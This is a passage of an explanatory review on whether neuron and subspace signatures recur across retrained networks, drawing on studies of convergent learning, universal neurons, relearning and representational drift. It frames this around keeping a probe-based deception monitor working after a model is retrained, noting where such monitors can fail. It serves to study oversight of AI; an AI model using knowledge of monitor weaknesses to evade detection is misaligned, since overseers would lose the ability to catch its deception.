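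The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Neuron 512 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 512 in another. A signature could still recur at the level of single neurons, if each neuron has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs. It could also recur as a subspace, if a group of neurons in each network carries the same information but spreads it differently across the neurons. Or only the pattern of overlap between tasks could recur. For example, addition and subtraction might share many neurons in both networks, while translation shares few with either, even if the neurons in the two networks respond differently to inputs.

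A subspace can recur across networks even when single neurons don't. Suppose network A has two neurons with activations x and y, which vary independently and by the same amount, and network B has two neurons with activations (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Every correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is then only about 0.71 in size. But adding B's two activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly x, and subtracting them instead gives y, so the subspace is the same. With four neurons per network mixed evenly in this way, every correlation would be 0.5 in size, and with 100 it would be 0.1.

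### Matching filters across four image networks

Yixuan Li and colleagues trained four image networks of the same design on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. All four were right about 58.7% of the time. The researchers ran the same photographs through each network and calculated the correlation between every filter in one network and every filter in the same layer of another:

r_ij = average of (a_i − μ_i)(b_j − μ_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

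Here a_i and b_j are the two filters' activations at the same place in the same photograph, and μ and σ are each filter's average and standard deviation.

They then matched filters between the networks in two ways. One method matched each filter to its most correlated counterpart, even if several filters shared the same one. The other paired the filters one-to-one to maximize the total correlation. The two methods agreed for many filters, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated. This may be because the networks devote different numbers of filters to the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, the sixth has to pair with something unrelated.

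| Layer | Filters with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

In the first layer, filters for edges at particular angles and for blobs of colour recurred across networks. Every layer had some nearly identical pairs of filters, but also filters that seemed to exist in only one network. Repeating the matching with mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same results.

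A filter with no single counterpart in the other network might still be reproduced by several filters together. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each filter in one network from a weighted sum of the filters in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 filters gave fairly accurate predictions. In the second, an average of 2.5 filters predicted almost as well as all of them. They concluded that these layers mix a local code, in which one filter represents a feature, with a slightly distributed code, in which a few filters represent it together.

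The evidence is weaker for the second layer than for the first. With the strongest penalty, which leaves almost no filters to predict with, the error was about 0.5 in every layer. With all the filters, it was 0.17 in the first layer and 0.37 in the second, so the weighted sums seem to have explained about two thirds of the variation in the first layer and a quarter in the second.

In the fifth layer, the weighted sums explained only about 3% of the variation, but this may be a failure of the method. A quarter of the filters in that layer had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Each counterpart would explain at least 25% of its filter's variation, so together they would explain at least about 6% of the whole layer's. Properly trained weighted sums should have done at least as well.

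The researchers also clustered the filters of two networks together, which allowed groups of different sizes to match. One cluster contained four filters from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects.

Even filters with clear counterparts can differ in how active they are. A second-layer filter for horizontal lines had an average activation of 122 in one network, but similar filters averaged about 27 in two others. In the fourth network, no such filter was among the eight most active. A signature made by ranking filters by activity could therefore include a filter in one network and leave out its counterpart in another.

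### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested for matching subspaces more systematically. They treated each neuron's activations over many images as one long list of numbers, z. A group X in one network matches a group Y in another if every neuron in each group is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in the other group. For a neuron x in X, this means

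distance from z_x to the nearest weighted sum of Y ≤ ε × length of z_x

where ε is the error allowed. Their algorithm starts with all the neurons in a layer of both networks. It removes any neuron that it can't predict well enough from the other network's remaining neurons, and repeats this until no more need to go. The neurons left over form the largest possible match.

Very few neurons were left in most convolutional layers, and almost none in deep networks. Layers near the input and output matched better, but even there, hardly any single neurons or small groups matched each other. This appears to contradict the earlier study, which found many close counterparts in the first layer.

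Much of the disagreement could come from how strict the test is. Suppose the best prediction of a neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with its real activation. Yixuan Li and colleagues would count this as a good match. But if the neuron's activations average zero, the error is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the length of its activation vector, so Wang and colleagues' algorithm removes the neuron for any ε below 0.6. Removing it may make neurons in the other network harder to predict, so that the algorithm removes them too. A few unmatched neurons could therefore lead it to remove much of a layer. Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks really learn different representations or whether their measure is a poor one.

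A graded measure of similarity gives a more positive result. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) converted one image network's activations to match another's, using the best one-to-one pairing of neurons, the best rotation and the best weighted sums. They then measured how well the converted activations correlated with the other network's. Rotations did nearly as well as weighted sums, so the networks represented images in similar ways overall.

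One-to-one pairing scored lower, but still above chance. In VGG19, one of the ImageNet networks, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers. Replacing one network's neurons with random mixtures of them lowered the range to 0.17 to 0.56, so single neurons agreed more than arbitrary mixtures did.

On 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches and silhouettes, early layers matched across networks about as well as usual, but later layers matched less well. A signature that matches across networks on ordinary inputs may therefore fail to match on unusual ones, which are often the inputs a monitor most needs to handle.

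### Neurons that matter but don't have to recur

In a network without activation functions, rotating a layer's values would do no harm, because the next layer could reverse the rotation. Two such networks could therefore work equally well with different neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether this is also true of ordinary image networks. They rotated a layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The network became much less accurate, with errors similar to those of a network whose early layers had random weights.

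So a network can't use just any mixture of its neurons, and researchers call this having a privileged basis. But many different bases may work well. Brown and colleagues paired up the neurons of separately trained networks and found that the agreement was far from perfect and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones.

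This is compatible with the results for VGG19 because the baselines differ. Kapoor and colleagues compared trained neurons with random mixtures of trained neurons, whereas Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. Untrained layers compute fairly simple functions of the image, so counterparts may be easier to find in them. If so, training could reduce the agreement but still leave it higher than it would be for random mixtures.

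Agreement rose considerably when the second network reused the first network's first two blocks of layers and only the remaining layers were trained. This suggests that signatures should change less under fine-tuning than under retraining from scratch, since a fine-tuned model starts with all of the original's neurons.

Theory also suggests that single neurons should recur if the task is hard enough. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks carry exactly the same information, up to weighted sums, in a pair of successive layers, every neuron whose activation function makes a difference to the task must have a counterpart in the other network. In the earlier example, applying ReLU to x produces a bend at x = 0, while applying it to x + y produces a bend where x + y = 0. No weighted sum of B's outputs can reproduce the bend at x = 0, so the next layers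 would not match.

The theorem guarantees that the share of matching neurons is at least

(fewest neurons with which the layer can do the task) / (neurons in the layer)

If a task needs at least 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 30% must match. Real networks have many spare and near-duplicate neurons, so the guarantee may be weak in practice, and no two real networks match exactly to begin with. (The paper also has a version for approximate matches.)

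Yamins and Nayebi explain that networks are similar because hard tasks have few good solutions. But Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement between networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before the networks reached their best performance. They attribute the agreement mainly to the images and the design of the networks. They measured it with rotations, so their result provides little information about when single neurons start to match.

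### Universal neurons in language models

Kapoor and colleagues found no sign of shared neurons in vision transformers. Replacing the units of one network with random mixtures did not change the one-to-one scores. But they measured the state of a summary token at each layer rather than the neurons in the middle of the MLP block. Each of those neurons has its own activation function, so there is more reason to expect them to recur.

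In GPT-2, about 1% to 5% of MLP neurons recur across models trained from different random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by comparing neuron activity in five such models on 100 million tokens of text. These "universal" neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs, and most had a clear interpretation.

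Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five models through training. For each neuron, they took its best correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its best correlation with a random mixture of that model's neurons. They counted the neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. By this measure, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. With a cutoff of 0.4, the final figure was 11.3%.

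More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This is some evidence that they kept the same role, but it is not conclusive, because Nandan and colleagues compared the models with each other at each checkpoint rather than comparing each neuron with itself at earlier checkpoints.

Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than removing the others. The paper describes the comparison as removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total. It is hard to believe that removing so many would have almost no effect, so the researchers may have removed a smaller sample.

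Universal neurons may also be poor task signatures, because some of their roles are useful for almost any text. Gurnee and colleagues found that some switch off attention heads and others make the model more or less certain about the next token.

### Concepts that come back after removal

In the film-review team's experiments with word embeddings, networks retrained without an important dimension did just as well. Language models can recover from much greater damage. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

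| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT almost completely lost the ability but regained most of it within two epochs (passes through the training data). In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the selected ones, so the selected neurons can't have been especially important for the task.

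In DistilBERT, neurons sensitive to place names were most common in the last layer before retraining, and two layers earlier afterwards. The neurons that took over tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining. Lo and colleagues caution that the exact relationship between the neurons' old and new meanings is unclear. Still, a list of place-name neurons made before retraining would have been useless afterwards, since the model had relearned the task without any of them.

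### Drift during ordinary training

Neurons can also change roles when nobody removes anything. Neuroscientists have observed that the neurons carrying a representation in an animal's brain change over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. They call this representational drift. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) looked for such drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, using the method for measuring neuron labels described earlier. Wilam compared 35 of the copies that the model's developers released from many stages of its training, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. At each stage, Wilam counted the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to a part of the Python language as the carriers of that part.

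For 16 of the 169 parts of Python, the grammar determines or limits what comes next, so Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted it. These predictions had mostly stopped improving by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training, but the model's dependence on the carriers kept growing. Removing the current carriers, compared with removing random neurons, typically made the correct token 6% less likely at 4.19 billion tokens, 22% at 84 billion and 33% at the end.

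Meanwhile, the carriers kept changing. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Two sets of prompts at the same stage gave lists of carriers that shared about 84% of their neurons, so measurement noise explains little of the change. The turnover slowed during training but didn't stop for any of the 169 parts. To test whether the method could detect a stop, Wilam added artificial ones to the data. The method detected 99% of the abrupt stops but missed gradual ones at 1 trillion tokens or later.

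Removing the old carriers from the final model made the correct token about 13% less likely than removing random neurons did. With only 14 parts of Python to compare, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The old carriers may have kept some of their function, but clearly less than the current carriers had.

Neurons that stopped being carriers became carriers again about 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were not carriers at the same moment. But the full set of carriers from an earlier stage never returned. This suggests that each part of Python has a larger pool of suitable neurons and that the strongest responders at any moment are a changing sample from it.

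Wilam thinks the most likely explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training drifts among them. In the one layer measured, the weights moved less than they would have if every training step had been independent, and this became more pronounced over time. That fits a random walk within a shrinking region, though the study doesn't show why the region shrinks. The study covers only one training run of one model.

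How much the neurons change during training may depend on how researchers choose them, but choosing those that contribute most to a task does not guarantee stability. Wilam discusses two 2026 studies with different results. Yao and colleagues followed the neurons that contributed most to subject-verb agreement in a small language model. The number fell during training from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persisted. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, however, the top 1% of neurons for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between distant checkpoints.

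### What the evidence supports

A probe could still detect when Python code used a construct in its grammatical role at every trained stage that Wilam tested, with a typical accuracy above 99%. But each stage had its own probe, so the information could have moved to a different subspace as the neurons changed. Applying an old probe to a later stage without retraining it would better test whether the subspace stayed the same.

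Patterns of overlap are easier to compare because they don't require matching neurons. Han and colleagues found more neurons shared within domains than between them in all six large language models they compared, although similar prompts may explain part of this. The overlaps can also change during training. In OpenCoder, the share of carriers in common fell for about 80% of pairs of Python constructs, though the same pairs may still have shared the most.

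The evidence is therefore strongest for similar subspaces in image networks, and fairly good for similar patterns of overlap in language models. Single neurons recur often in the first layers of image networks, but only a small minority do in language models. For the deception monitor, a recurring pattern of overlap would be little help, because it doesn't identify which neurons to read. A recurring subspace would be more useful, because the company could run the same ordinary text through both models, fit weighted sums that convert the new model's activations into the old model's, and apply the old probe to the converted activations. If the probe still detected deception, the signature would have survived retraining, even if all the neurons involved had changed.
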